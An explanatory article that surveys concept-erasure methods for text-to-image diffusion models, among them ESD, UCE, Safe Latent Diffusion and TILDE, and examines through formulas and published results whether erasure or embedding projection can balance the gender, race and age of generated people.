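*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides erasure methods into those that train the model further, those that calculate new weights directly, and those that intervene only while the model generates a picture.

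### Training the model to avoid a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, uses further training, also known as fine-tuning. The aim is a new model whose probability of producing an image x is

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here c is the concept to erase, P_old(x) is the probability that the original model produces image x without a prompt, and P_old(c | x) is the probability that x shows c. The strength of the erasure is η, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by P_old(c | x) makes images that show the concept more clearly rarer.

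A diffusion model does not calculate these probabilities, but its noise estimates indicate how to change an unfinished picture to make it more probable. The formula therefore translates into a target for the noise estimate:

target = ε_old(xₜ, t) − η · [ε_old(xₜ, c, t) − ε_old(xₜ, t)]

xₜ is the unfinished picture at step t. The original model's noise estimate is ε_old(xₜ, t) with an empty prompt and ε_old(xₜ, c, t) with a prompt that names the concept. The difference in brackets is what the concept's name adds to the estimate, and the formula subtracts it.

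Training uses two copies of the model, one of which stays frozen. Each step works as follows:

1. The copy in training partly generates a picture from the concept's name, such as "Van Gogh".
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt.
3. The program combines the two estimates into the target.
4. The program adjusts the copy in training so that its own estimate for "Van Gogh" moves closer to the target.

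Suppose one number in the frozen copy's estimate is 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. A model that ignored the name would give 0.2, so ESD trains the model to move away from Van Gogh's style when it receives his name. Negative guidance would do the same at generation time, but ESD builds the change into the weights. The method needs no training pictures, and the researchers trained for only 1,000 steps.

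The effect depends on which weights the program adjusts. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the picture, so it mostly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u changes the other layers, so it can remove a concept that the prompt never mentions. The researchers recommend ESD-x for artists' styles, because ESD-u also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from pictures in other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-u for nudity, because a model can produce nudity from prompts that do not ask for it.

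In a test of style erasure, 13 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five genuine works. Other genuine works by the artist scored 3.85 on average, and Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21. After erasure with ESD-x, the imitations' score fell to 1.12.

Nudity was harder to remove completely. At the lowest strength, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Higher strengths removed more nudity but made the model worse at drawing ordinary objects, as measured by how often an image classifier recognised them.

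| Strength η | Reduction in nudity | Reduction in accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The researchers also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased object, but it also fell from 78.2% to 63.2% for the other nine. When churches were erased, accuracy for them fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model removed the crosses and kept the buildings. *CRCE* (2025) attributes such problems to ESD's training objective, which targets a single concept and does not account for related ones.

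ESD was designed for older diffusion models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that the original procedure does not work with Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images by a different process. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD objective adapted for newer flow models, with predicted velocities in place of noise estimates.

### Calculating new cross-attention weights

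Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues published later in 2023, replaces the training loop with a single calculation that takes less than a minute. UCE changes the cross-attention matrices Wₖ and Wᵥ, which produce each word's key and value. The same calculation applies to both, so W can stand for either.

The user supplies a list E of concepts to edit and a list P of concepts to preserve. For each concept in E, the user also chooses an anchor concept, such as "art" for a painter's name. If cᵢ is the embedding of the painter's name and c* is the embedding of "art", the desired output for the name is

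vᵢ* = W_old · c*

This is the output that the original matrix gives for "art". The new matrix W should minimise

Σ over E of ‖W·cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ over P of ‖W·cⱼ − W_old·cⱼ‖²

The first sum measures how far each erased concept's output is from its anchor's output. The second measures how far the output for each preserved concept cⱼ has moved from its original value. Both sums are quadratic in W, so setting the derivative to zero gives the best matrix directly:

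W = (Σ over E of vᵢ*·cᵢᵀ + Σ over P of W_old·cⱼ·cⱼᵀ) · (Σ over E of cᵢ·cᵢᵀ + Σ over P of cⱼ·cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and −1 denotes the inverse of a matrix. The first bracket combines the embeddings with the outputs they should produce. The second bracket corrects for overlap between the embeddings. The second bracket has an inverse only if the embeddings cover every dimension of the embedding space, so the researchers add one preservation term for each dimension.

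A toy example shows why the preserve list matters. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with "Van Gogh" at (1, 0), "art" at (0, 1) and "Monet" at (0.6, 0.8). Let W_old be (4, 1). We redirect "Van Gogh" to "art" twice, preserving only "art" the first time and both "art" and "Monet" the second.

| Word | Original output | After the edit, "Monet" not preserved | After the edit, "Monet" preserved |
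|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 4 | 1 | 1.54 |
| art | 1 | 1 | 1.72 |
| Monet | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

If "Monet" is not on the preserve list, erasing "Van Gogh" removes more than half of Monet's value because their embeddings overlap. Adding "Monet" to the list limits the damage but makes the erasure less complete. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room to change one concept without changing another, but a long enough preserve list still makes the erasure less complete.

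Gandikota and colleagues tested this limit by erasing some of 1,000 artists and preserving the rest. Image quality held up until they had erased about 100 artists and collapsed by 500. Preserving artists also helped protect those who were neither erased nor preserved. When the researchers erased ten artists, they had to preserve at least 500 to leave these other artists almost unaffected.

For nudity, the researchers used an empty prompt as the anchor, so that the word would add nothing specific to the picture. This reduced nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u in the same test. The earlier paper reported 83% for ESD-u on the same set of prompts, so these percentages are hard to compare across papers. The researchers also used the same equation for debiasing, with different target outputs.

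### Steering away from a concept during generation

Safe Latent Diffusion changes no weights at all. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, modified the guidance formula instead. Simple negative guidance replaces the empty prompt with an unwanted concept, but Safe Latent Diffusion keeps the empty prompt and adds a third noise estimate for the unwanted concept c:

guided estimate = ε(x) + g · [ε(x, y) − ε(x) − γ]

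γ = μ · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here x is the unfinished picture, y is the user's prompt, c is the unwanted concept and g is the guidance scale. The estimate ε(x) uses the empty prompt, ε(x, y) uses the user's prompt and ε(x, c) uses the unwanted concept. The correction γ is the direction in which the concept would push the picture, multiplied by a strength μ.

The program sets μ separately for every number in the estimate:

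μ = min(1, s · |ε(x, y) − ε(x, c)|) if ε(x, y) − ε(x, c) < λ, and 0 otherwise

The scale s controls how quickly the correction reaches full strength, and the threshold λ controls how much of the picture it affects. This formula has a minimum where the published one has a maximum, to match the cap of 1 described in the paper's text.

Suppose one number in the estimate is 0.2 with an empty prompt, 0.5 with the user's prompt and 0.6 with the unwanted concept. With g = 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. With s = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, the correction is at full strength, so γ = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55. If the unwanted concept gave 0.1 instead, the difference between the prompt and the concept would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is above the threshold λ, and the result would stay at 2.45. The threshold is meant to leave harmless parts of the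 picture unchanged.

Most settings also delay the correction for the first few steps so the overall composition can form. A momentum term strengthens the correction wherever it keeps pointing in the same direction. The researchers found that medium settings might put a nude figure in a bikini, while stronger settings added more clothing.

To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts, known as I2P, which later became a standard test of erasure. The prompts come from a website where people share images made with Stable Diffusion, and only 1.5% contain toxic language. They defined the unwanted concept as a single list of about 20 terms, including "hate", "nudity" and "weapons".

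| Method | Images classified as inappropriate |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 39% |
| Simple negative prompt | 18% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 29% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 19% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 13% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 9% |

The classifiers wrongly flag about 9% of harmless images, so the true rate at the maximum setting may be close to zero. However, that setting can change the image a lot.

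A company can adjust this kind of guidance for each user or request without retraining the model. But anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove the extra step, which was the main reason Gandikota and colleagues gave for changing the weights instead. This objection matters less for a commercial service that keeps the model on its own servers.

### What should the model produce instead?

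The choice of an anchor can be arbitrary. "Art" is a natural replacement for a painter's name, but a cartoon character could be replaced by an animal, another character or an empty landscape. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should first specify the mix of images the model should produce after erasure, and then find a way to train the model to produce it.

Their ideal is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted images, which would be too expensive to build for each request. As an approximation, they look for the output distribution that is closest to the original, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, while keeping the average evidence of the concept below a chosen limit. The solution is

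p_new(x | y) = p_old(x | y) · exp(−β·E(x)) / Z(y)

The original model produces image x from prompt y with probability p_old(x | y). The energy E(x) measures how strongly the image shows the unwanted concept and is zero if the concept is absent. The number β sets the strength of the erasure, and Z(y) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The more clearly an image shows the concept, the less often the model should produce it. All images without the concept become more frequent by the same factor, so their frequencies relative to one another stay the same.

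For example, suppose the prompt "a cartoon animal" produces Pikachu half the time and β·E is 3 for every picture of Pikachu. The formula multiplies Pikachu's probability by exp(−3), or about 0.05, before rescaling.

| Image | Original model | TILDE's target | Every Pikachu replaced by a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Cat | 30% | 57% | 80% |
| Dog | 20% | 38% | 20% |

The original model draws three cats for every two dogs, and TILDE's target keeps that ratio. Using "cat" as the anchor changes it to four cats for every dog.

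ESD is a partial exception to George and colleagues' statement that common erasure objectives do not specify the final distribution. Its first formula has the same form as TILDE's if E(x) is the logarithm of P_old(c | x) and β is η. However, ESD's formula starts from the images that the model produces without a prompt, while TILDE's starts from those it produces for the user's prompt. ESD's formula also lacks TILDE's cut-off. With η = 1, an image with a 0.1% probability of showing the concept becomes ten times more frequent relative to one with a 1% probability, although neither is likely to show it.

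TILDE uses CLIP to measure how similar each image is to short descriptions of the concept, such as "a photo of Pikachu". The energy is zero if the average similarity is below a threshold and grows exponentially above it. In a test with Pikachu, removing the threshold reduced accuracy on related characters from 76% to 8%.

Sampling directly from the formula is impractical because calculating Z(y) would require a sum over every possible image. The researchers therefore fine-tune a small set of added weights so that the model produces each image with a probability proportional to its score. Training the model only to maximize the score would tend to make it repeat a few safe pictures. When they trained it that way to erase Pikachu, accuracy on unrelated prompts fell from 88% to 33%. They prove that their method reaches the target if every denoising step satisfies a balance condition, but acknowledge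 that training only approximates it. Erasing one concept takes three to five hours on a high-end processor.

The main comparison covers five objects, four characters (including the likenesses of Brad Pitt and Lionel Messi) and three styles. The researchers did not test the method on demographic groups. In the table below, "erased" is the share of images in which a vision-language model no longer found the concept, and "related" is the accuracy on similar concepts, such as Squirtle after Pikachu is erased.

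| Method | Objects: erased, related | Characters: erased, related | Styles: erased, related |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 74%, 58% | 97%, 36% | 55%, 81% |
| ESD-x | 77%, 58% | 98%, 23% | 70%, 71% |
| UCE | 62%, 87% | 92%, 57% | 29%, 93% |
| TILDE | 97%, 72% | 99%, 64% | 88%, 76% |

TILDE erased the most in every category, although UCE preserved related objects and styles better. The result is more convincing because the vision-language model is separate from the CLIP model that guided the training. However, the comparison is unfair to ESD-x on characters, because its Pikachu results are zero on every measure of retention and image-text similarity, which suggests a failed run or missing data. Without Pikachu, its accuracy on related characters would be 30% instead of 23%.

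Other comparisons rank the older methods differently. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that UCE erased objects most thoroughly but preserved other objects worst. In its developers' test, UCE was better than ESD-u at both erasing and preserving, with accuracy of 2.6% on erased objects and 79.8% on the others. Different anchors, preserve lists and test objects could explain the disagreement, so no single ranking is reliable.

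### How researchers score erasure

Most evaluations measure whether the concept is gone, whether the model can still draw other things, and whether its pictures still look good. Kim and Qi give the usual formula for the first:

erasure score = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = c]

The researchers generate N images from prompts that ask for the erased concept c, and a classifier f labels each image xᵢ. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the label is c and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of images that still show c. The survey calls this score the "erasure success rate", although a lower score means better erasure. The same calculation with prompts for other concepts measures retention, where higher is better.

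Researchers measure image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from two sets of images. A lower distance is better. The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its prompt. Both tests usually use captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Erasing nudity with ESD-u slightly improved Stable Diffusion's FID, from 14.50 to 13.68, possibly because COCO contains no nudity.

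A good score does not guarantee that the concept is gone for good, since erased concepts can resurface.

None of these scores measures who appears in the images. A retention test checks whether a picture of a doctor shows a doctor, so a model that drew only men could get full marks. The CLIP score rates each image separately, so it cannot detect a skew across many images. FID compares whole sets of images and might change if the mix of people changed, but it would not show which groups had become more or less common. George and colleagues calculate FID against the original model's images, so if that model drew mostly men, a more balanced mix could worsen the score.

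## Can erasing a concept balance who appears in the images?

If a model draws too many men, one possible remedy is to suppress the concept "man". Another is to erase gender itself, so that the word "doctor" no longer suggests a man or a woman. Researchers have tried versions of both, but neither reliably produces a balanced mix, because erasure removes a concept without controlling how many people of each group appear.

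### How erasure changes the odds

George and colleagues do not apply their target for erasure to demographic groups, but its effect on them takes only a few lines to derive. The target is

p_new(x | y) = p_old(x | y) · exp(−β·E(x)) / Z(y)

where E(x) measures how strongly image x shows the erased concept, β is the strength of the erasure, and Z(y) makes the probabilities for prompt y add up to 1. We can think of exp(−β·E(x)) as the image's weight. It is 1 for an image without the concept and close to 0 for an image that shows it strongly.

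Adding up the formula over all images of men gives men's new share:

P_new(men) = P_old(men) · m / Z(y)

Here m is the average weight of the images of men that the original model produces for the prompt. Women's new share has the same form, with their own average weight w. Dividing men's share by women's removes Z(y):

new odds = old odds × m / w

The odds are the number of men for each woman, so erasure can change the balance between men and women only through the ratio of their average weights.

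If the concept appears in the same share of each group's images, m equals w and the skew does not change. Suppose a model draws nine men for each woman in response to "a CEO", and its developers erase a company logo that appears in the same share of images of men as of women. The model still draws nine men for each woman. The formula keeps the relative frequencies of all images without the concept. This is desirable when the concept is Pikachu, but it also preserves any skew in those images.

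If the concept is "man" and the erasure is complete, m is 0 and a model that drew 90% men now draws 100% women. Erasing something that one group shows more often than the other partly shifts the odds towards the other group. Erasing nudity could have this effect.

The same reasoning applies to more than two groups. Suppose a prompt produces 80% White people, 15% Black people and 5% Asian people. Completely erasing "White person" leaves 75% Black people and 25% Asian people, because the ratio between those two groups is still three to one. A group that the model never generates for this prompt stays absent.

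Real methods only approximate this target, and some may hardly affect neutral prompts. ESD-x, for example, works mostly on prompts that name the erased concept, and "a photo of a doctor" does not contain the word "man". Erasing "man" this way could stop people from getting a male nurse when they ask for one, without changing how many of the generated doctors are men.

### Partial suppression

A developer can suppress images of men partially instead of erasing them completely. If a prompt produces nine men for each woman, weighting each image of a man by 1/9 and each image of a woman by 1 produces an even split. In the formula, β·E is then about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) for images of men and 0 for images of women. The best argument for using erasure against bias is that partial suppression can, in theory, balance a prompt exactly.

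But the right weight for one prompt is wrong for others.

| Men before | Men after a weight of 1/9 | Weight on men that would give 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 1/99 |
| 90% | 50% | 1/9 |
| 70% | 21% | 3/7 |
| 50% | 10% | 1 (no suppression) |
| 10% | 1% | 9 (so suppress women instead) |

A weight that balances "a CEO" would remove nearly all the men from the images for a prompt that already produced mostly women, such as "a nurse". It would also interfere with explicit requests. If "a male nurse" originally produced a man 98% of the time, it would do so only 84% of the time.

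The developer therefore has to set the strength separately for each prompt. This requires a target mix and a measurement of the model's current mix, and an erasure method supplies neither.

The strength also has to be fairly precise, with β·E within 0.2 of the right value, to bring men's share within five percentage points of 50%. For very skewed prompts, measuring the skew is a bigger obstacle. Suppose 99.5% of a model's nurses are women, but the developer sees 99 women in a sample of 100 images and gives women a weight of 1/99. The right weight is about half that, so women still make up 67% of the nurses. Developers can get around this by repeatedly adjusting the strength and generating more images, but suppression is then one part of a method that aims at a chosen mix.

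### Suppressing the most common trait

Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, tested suppression without a target mix. Their method, DeCoDi, adapts Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers a picture away from an unwanted concept while the model generates it. In DeCoDi, the unwanted concept is the trait that the model shows too often. The researchers suppressed "female" for nurses, "white" for firefighters and "elderly" for CEOs, using SDXL. DeCoDi keeps the guidance formula of Safe Latent Diffusion but calculates the correction γ as

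γ = s_b · [ε(z, b) − ε(z)] + s_m · v

where z is the unfinished picture and b is a description of the unwanted trait. The noise estimate ε(z, b) uses that description, and ε(z) uses an empty prompt. The number s_b sets the strength of the suppression, and s_m sets the strength of v, a running average of earlier corrections. The formula contains no target share and no count of the images generated so far, so the program has no way of knowing when to stop suppressing women.

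GPT-4o wrote the trait descriptions. The one for nurses included "woman", "ponytail", "nurturing demeanor" and "young female". For each occupation, the researchers generated 200 images with the original model and 200 with suppression. Two people labelled all 1,200 images in random order, without knowing which model had produced each one. The percentages below combine both people's labels.

| Prompt | Suppressed trait | Before | After |
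|---|---|---|---|
| "the face of a nurse" | Female | 99.5% | 13% |
| "the face of firefighter" | White | 88.5% | 11.25% |
| "the face of a CEO" | Elderly | 55.75% | 0.5% |

In all three cases, the suppressed group went from the most common to well below an equal share. Nurses changed from almost all women to 87% men, and CEOs from mostly elderly to 87.5% young. The racial mix of firefighters was far from that of the world's population, because fewer than 1% looked Asian, although the White share was close to the global share, which Wei and colleagues put at about 11%.

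Suppressing old age only slightly changed the CEOs' gender balance, from 99.5% male to 96.5% male. We would expect this from the odds formula if the men and women looked about equally old. The description also included both "older man" and "older woman", so it did not single out either gender.

The odds formula also gives a rough estimate of how far the method overshot. The table below compares the weight implied by the result with the weight that would have produced equal shares (a half for each of two genders, a quarter for each of four racial groups and a third for each of three age groups).

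| Suppressed trait | Weight for an equal share | Weight implied by the result |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1/199 | About 1/1,300 |
| White firefighters | 1/23 | About 1/61 |
| Elderly CEOs | 1/2.5 | About 1/250 |

By this calculation, the suppression was about three times too strong for firefighters, seven times for nurses and 100 times for CEOs. The figures for nurses and CEOs are very rough because each depends on a share of 0.5%, or two labels out of 400. Even so, the weights that would have worked differ by a factor of about 80. The paper lists the same settings for all three prompts but gives no value for the suppression strength s_b.

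Suppressing "white" with DeCoDi also changed the ratio of "black" to "indian" labels for firefighters. Before suppression, the raters gave 39 "black" labels and 7 "indian" labels, a ratio of more than five to one. Afterwards, they gave 187 and 165. The ratio would have stayed the same if suppression had increased both groups by the same factor. One likely reason for the change is that guidance redirects each picture as it forms, so a picture that would have shown a White firefighter shows someone else, and these replacements need not follow the other groups' original shares.

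Kupssinskü and colleagues interpret the results more favourably, concluding that DeCoDi is effective because it makes the images more diverse, needs no training and adds little computation. DeCoDi largely preserved clothing, backgrounds and poses, and the images matched their prompts about as well as before. By the researchers' own fairness measure, the results improved for nurses and firefighters, but they acknowledge that the images of CEOs were about as biased as before, in a different direction. Several other settings also improved fairness, which supports the argument that the right strength can help.

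Some side effects were also improvements. The White share of CEOs fell from 94% to 52.75%, and the Black share rose from 0% to 17.5%. Among nurses, the Black share rose from 17.25% to 42.25%.

This reading is reasonable if the goal is variety. The nurses go from 99.5% women to 87% men, which is a more even split, and the entropy of their gender rises from 0.05 to 0.56 bits. But entropy doesn't depend on which group is in the majority. Most real nurses are women, so this version is further from the workforce baseline than the original model was.

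Suppression also changed traits the researchers had not meant to change. The share of young nurses fell from 71.75% to 9.75%, while the elderly share rose from 2% to 33.5%. Kupssinskü and colleagues suspect that the model represents gender, race and age in overlapping ways. The words "young female" in the description may also have contributed, since they steered the model away from youth as well as women.

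Suppression also made the images harder to label. The two raters agreed on the race of 96% of the original firefighters but only 74% of the firefighters after suppression. For the gender of nurses, agreement fell from 99% to 92%. The researchers suspect that suppression produced faces with mixed characteristics. GPT-4o, which they tested as a possible replacement for human raters, agreed with each rater on only about 60% of the firefighters after suppression. A developer who used such a program to set the suppression strength would therefore have unreliable measurements of the images they were trying to balance.

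Even without suppression, the raters agreed on the age of only half of the CEOs, so the original share of elderly CEOs is uncertain. The direction of the change is much clearer, because after suppression the raters agreed on the age of 83% of the CEOs and almost never called them elderly.

### Removing gender from the prompt

Instead of suppressing one group, researchers can try to remove gender from the text embedding before it reaches the image generator. They first find a direction in the embedding space that separates prompts such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". They then remove the part of each embedding that lies along this direction:

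z′ = z − (z · u)u

where z is the original embedding, u is the gender direction with its length set to 1, and z · u measures how far z extends along it. This operation is called an orthogonal projection.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for gender and one for everything else.

| Prompt | Original embedding | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| "a male doctor" | (1, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
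| "a doctor" | (0.4, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| "a female doctor" | (−1, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |

The three prompts are now identical, so the generator has to treat them alike. The projection removes gender from the prompts, but it does not determine whether the generator draws a man or a woman. If the network has learned to draw a man 90% of the time when it receives (0, 0.8), all three prompts will produce men 90% of the time.

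*BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this point by comparing image generation with captioning. A program that describes photographs can write "a person", but a picture of a person's face nearly always looks male or female to a viewer. In the paper's tests, when the gender of the person in a photograph was unclear, the captioning program LLaVA-1.5 used a gendered word 36% of the time, and projection reduced this to 20%. In images from FLUX.1-dev, projection reduced the average share of the more common gender only from 93.2% to 92.1%.

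#### What linear erasure guarantees

The method LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, shows what removing an attribute from an embedding can and cannot achieve. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in an embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results, can learn nothing about an attribute if and only if every group has the same average embedding. For gender, the average embedding for men must equal the average for women. LEACE achieves this with the formula

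r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where x is an embedding and μ is the average of all the embeddings. The matrix W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with gender, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the gender information that a linear classifier could use. Of all the linear edits that do this, LEACE changes the embeddings least, as measured by the average squared distance. With only two groups, it removes at most one direction from the rescaled embeddings, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

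One test of LEACE used short biographies and a classifier that predicted each person's profession from an embedding. Erasing gender reduced the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of how unequally it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited embeddings, the measure rose to 0.158, although a linear classifier could no longer detect gender in those embeddings.

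Erasure suits predicting a profession from a biography better than it suits image generation. A biography often reveals the person's gender, which the classifier should ignore. A neutral prompt states no gender, but the image has to show one. LEACE limits what a linear classifier can learn about a concept from an embedding, but it does not specify what share of the generated people should be men. The LEACE paper tests the method on language models, not image generators.

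The guarantee is also limited to linear classifiers. An image generator is not linear, so it may be able to use gender information that LEACE leaves behind. LEACE's developers suspect that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can hide an attribute from every possible nonlinear network and leave the embedding undamaged.

LEACE also equalises the average embeddings of men and women across all the data, not within each profession. Suppose the embeddings of male and female doctors differ by +1 along some direction, and those of male and female nurses by −1. If all four groups are the same size, these differences cancel in the averages, but a network that can identify the profession can still tell men from women. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes between erasing an attribute globally and erasing it within each group relevant to the task.

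In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, projection left some gender information in the prompts. When a prompt asked for a man or a woman, FLUX.1 still produced the requested gender every time. The toy example is therefore too simple for this model, because real embeddings can carry gender in directions other than those the researchers removed. This is good for users who want to specify a gender, but incomplete erasure may be a second reason why the skew hardly changed.

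#### Tests on image generators

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested a linear erasure method called SAL on Stable Diffusion 3. *LEACE* proves that SAL can give the same guarantee against linear classifiers with suitable settings. Across 100 professions, SAL raised the gender fairness score from 0.167 to only 0.217, where 0 means that only one gender appears and 1 means an even split.

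Debias-VL takes a gentler approach. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, developed it first for classifiers, where it combines projection with a second step that shrinks the difference between paired prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". For image generators, they dropped the projection and kept only the shrinking step, because they wanted to balance gender instead of eliminating it. The new embedding is

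z* = (I + (λ/n) · Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ)⁻¹ · z

where each dᵢ is the difference between the embeddings in one of n pairs, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength. The matrix shrinks the embedding most along the directions in which the pairs differ most, and leaves it unchanged in directions where they do not differ at all. If there were only one pair, with a difference of length 1, λ = 9 would reduce the gender part of the embedding to a tenth of its size.

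The researchers calculated the matrix from 80 professions and tested it on 20 others with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The matrix reduced the average distance between the male and female versions of a prompt by 70%, from 0.54 to 0.16, but the gender skew in the images fell by only 14%, from 0.412 to 0.354 on their measure. In a smaller set of images labelled by people, the skew fell by 21%, from 0.472 to 0.372.

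Gandikota and colleagues also compared Debias-VL with their own debiasing method. Debias-VL reduced the relative deviation from an even split, averaged over 35 professions, from 0.67 to 0.55. The effect varied widely between professions.

| Profession | Deviation before | Deviation with Debias-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Sheriff | 0.99 | 0.82 |
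| Analyst | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Debias-VL worked well for teachers and librarians, hardly helped for sheriffs, and made the skew worse for analysts. It applies one matrix at the same strength to every prompt, so it cannot correct a profession that ends up too far from the target.

These studies use different measures, but all can be converted into the average share of the more common gender. With a very large sample, a model that produced both genders equally often would score 50%.

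| Method | Generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | Stable Diffusion 3 | 92% | 89% |
| Projection | FLUX.1-dev | 93% | 92% |
| Projection | FLUX.1-schnell | 99% | 97% |
| Debias-VL, developers' test | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 79% | 75% |
| Debias-VL, Gandikota and colleagues' test | Stable Diffusion | 84% | 78% |

The professions and classifiers also differ, so readers cannot use the table to rank the methods. But the average skew fell by at most six percentage points in every test.

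The methods worked much better when researchers added gender back in. Fu and colleagues combined a projection with random shifts along the direction that separates men from women, which raised the fairness score to 0.56. In a smaller comparison, a projection with shifts in random directions scored 0.167, while one with shifts along the gender direction scored 0.455. Varying gender at random therefore seems to matter more than removing it. Lin and colleagues added a calibrated push towards the less common gender, which reduced the more common gender's average share to 67.8% in FLUX.1-dev and 60.4% in FLUX.1-schnell.

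Naming a gender in each prompt did even better in the main test by Fu and colleagues, scoring 0.732. That is close to the best score anyone could expect, because with only 12 images per profession, even a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.77 due to chance.

Fu and colleagues also tested what gender bias remains after projection by shifting the embedding for firefighters by different amounts in the male and female directions. With no shift, the prompt still favoured men, and the images began to change from mostly men to mostly women only after a small shift in the female direction. The researchers attribute this to the prompts they used to calculate the projection, most of which described men. A default towards men in the image network could have the same effect. They also show a firefighter generated without the random shifts who is clean-shaven and, in their view, too neutral,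 while the version with the shifts has a beard.

### Forgetting "young woman" in a classifier

Erasing one group might also move people into another group instead of balancing the mix. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, using CLIP as a classifier and not testing an image generator. CLIP matched each of nearly 20,000 celebrity photographs to the closest of four short descriptions, one each for young women, young men, older women and older men.

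The researchers then made the classifier forget young women. In the simplest version, they replaced the embedding of "a photo of a young woman" with zeros, so the classifier never chose that description. Accuracy on young women fell from 98.76% to zero. Accuracy on older women rose by 71.19 percentage points, while accuracy on men of either age rose by less than one point. The researchers describe this as a transfer of accuracy from young women to older women, and warn that forgetting a group can amplify bias in the groups that remain.

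However, the 71 points measure how much more often the classifier correctly labels photographs of older women, not how many young women it now labels as old. The reported gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy was 72.98 points before the change. Since young women had the highest accuracy, the lowest must have been about 26%. Adding 71.19 points gives 96.97%, which exactly matches the gap reported afterwards, when accuracy on young women was zero. Accuracy on older women therefore rose from about 26% to 97%.

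The most likely explanation is that CLIP had been labelling most older women as young. Removing the competing label corrected those mistakes. This is an improvement for older women, but the paper's "redistribution score" counts it as bias because the score averages the size of all changes in accuracy, whether gains or losses.

The harm falls on young women, because the classifier now mislabels all 10,331 photographs of them. It may well label many of them "old woman", because in CLIP's embedding space the average photograph of a young woman is closer to that of an older woman (a cosine similarity of 0.945) than to that of a young man (0.885). The paper shows an example of this error, but the accuracy figures do not measure how common it is.

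Haruna and colleagues also tried projecting out the direction that separates young women from everyone else. Accuracy on young women fell only to 64%, while average accuracy on the other groups fell from 55% to 33%. The researchers suggest that perfect linear erasure is impossible here because the average embeddings of the two sets point in nearly the same direction, and they cite *LEACE* in support. But the formula in *LEACE* makes the two averages equal whatever the angle between them.

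These results do not show what an image generator would do, because a classifier has to assign each existing photograph to one of the remaining labels, while a generator can draw someone else. Even so, erasing a concept from a generator could leave a skewed mix of people. Suppose a prompt produces 60% young women, 30% young men, 5% older women and 5% older men. If erasing "young woman" followed George and colleagues' target exactly, 75% of the people would be young men, because they were the most common of the remaining groups. If a method instead replaced each young woman with someone from the most similar group in CLIP's embedding space, older women, that group would make up 65%.

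## Does erasing other content, such as nudity, change who appears?

Developers mostly use erasure on content such as nudity, logos and artists' styles, not on demographic groups. Removing this content can still change who appears if pictures of one group contain it more often than pictures of another, or if a detector flags harmless pictures of one group more often.

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of pictures of women and men, and a filter removes 20% of the pictures of women and 5% of the pictures of men. For every 80 women who remain there are 95 men, so women's share falls from 50% to 45.7%. The general rule resembles the one for erasing a group:

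new odds = old odds × (fraction of men kept / fraction of women kept)

Here the ratio of men to women rises by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, whatever the starting mix. If women made up 20% of the people in a profession's pictures, their share would fall to 17.4%.

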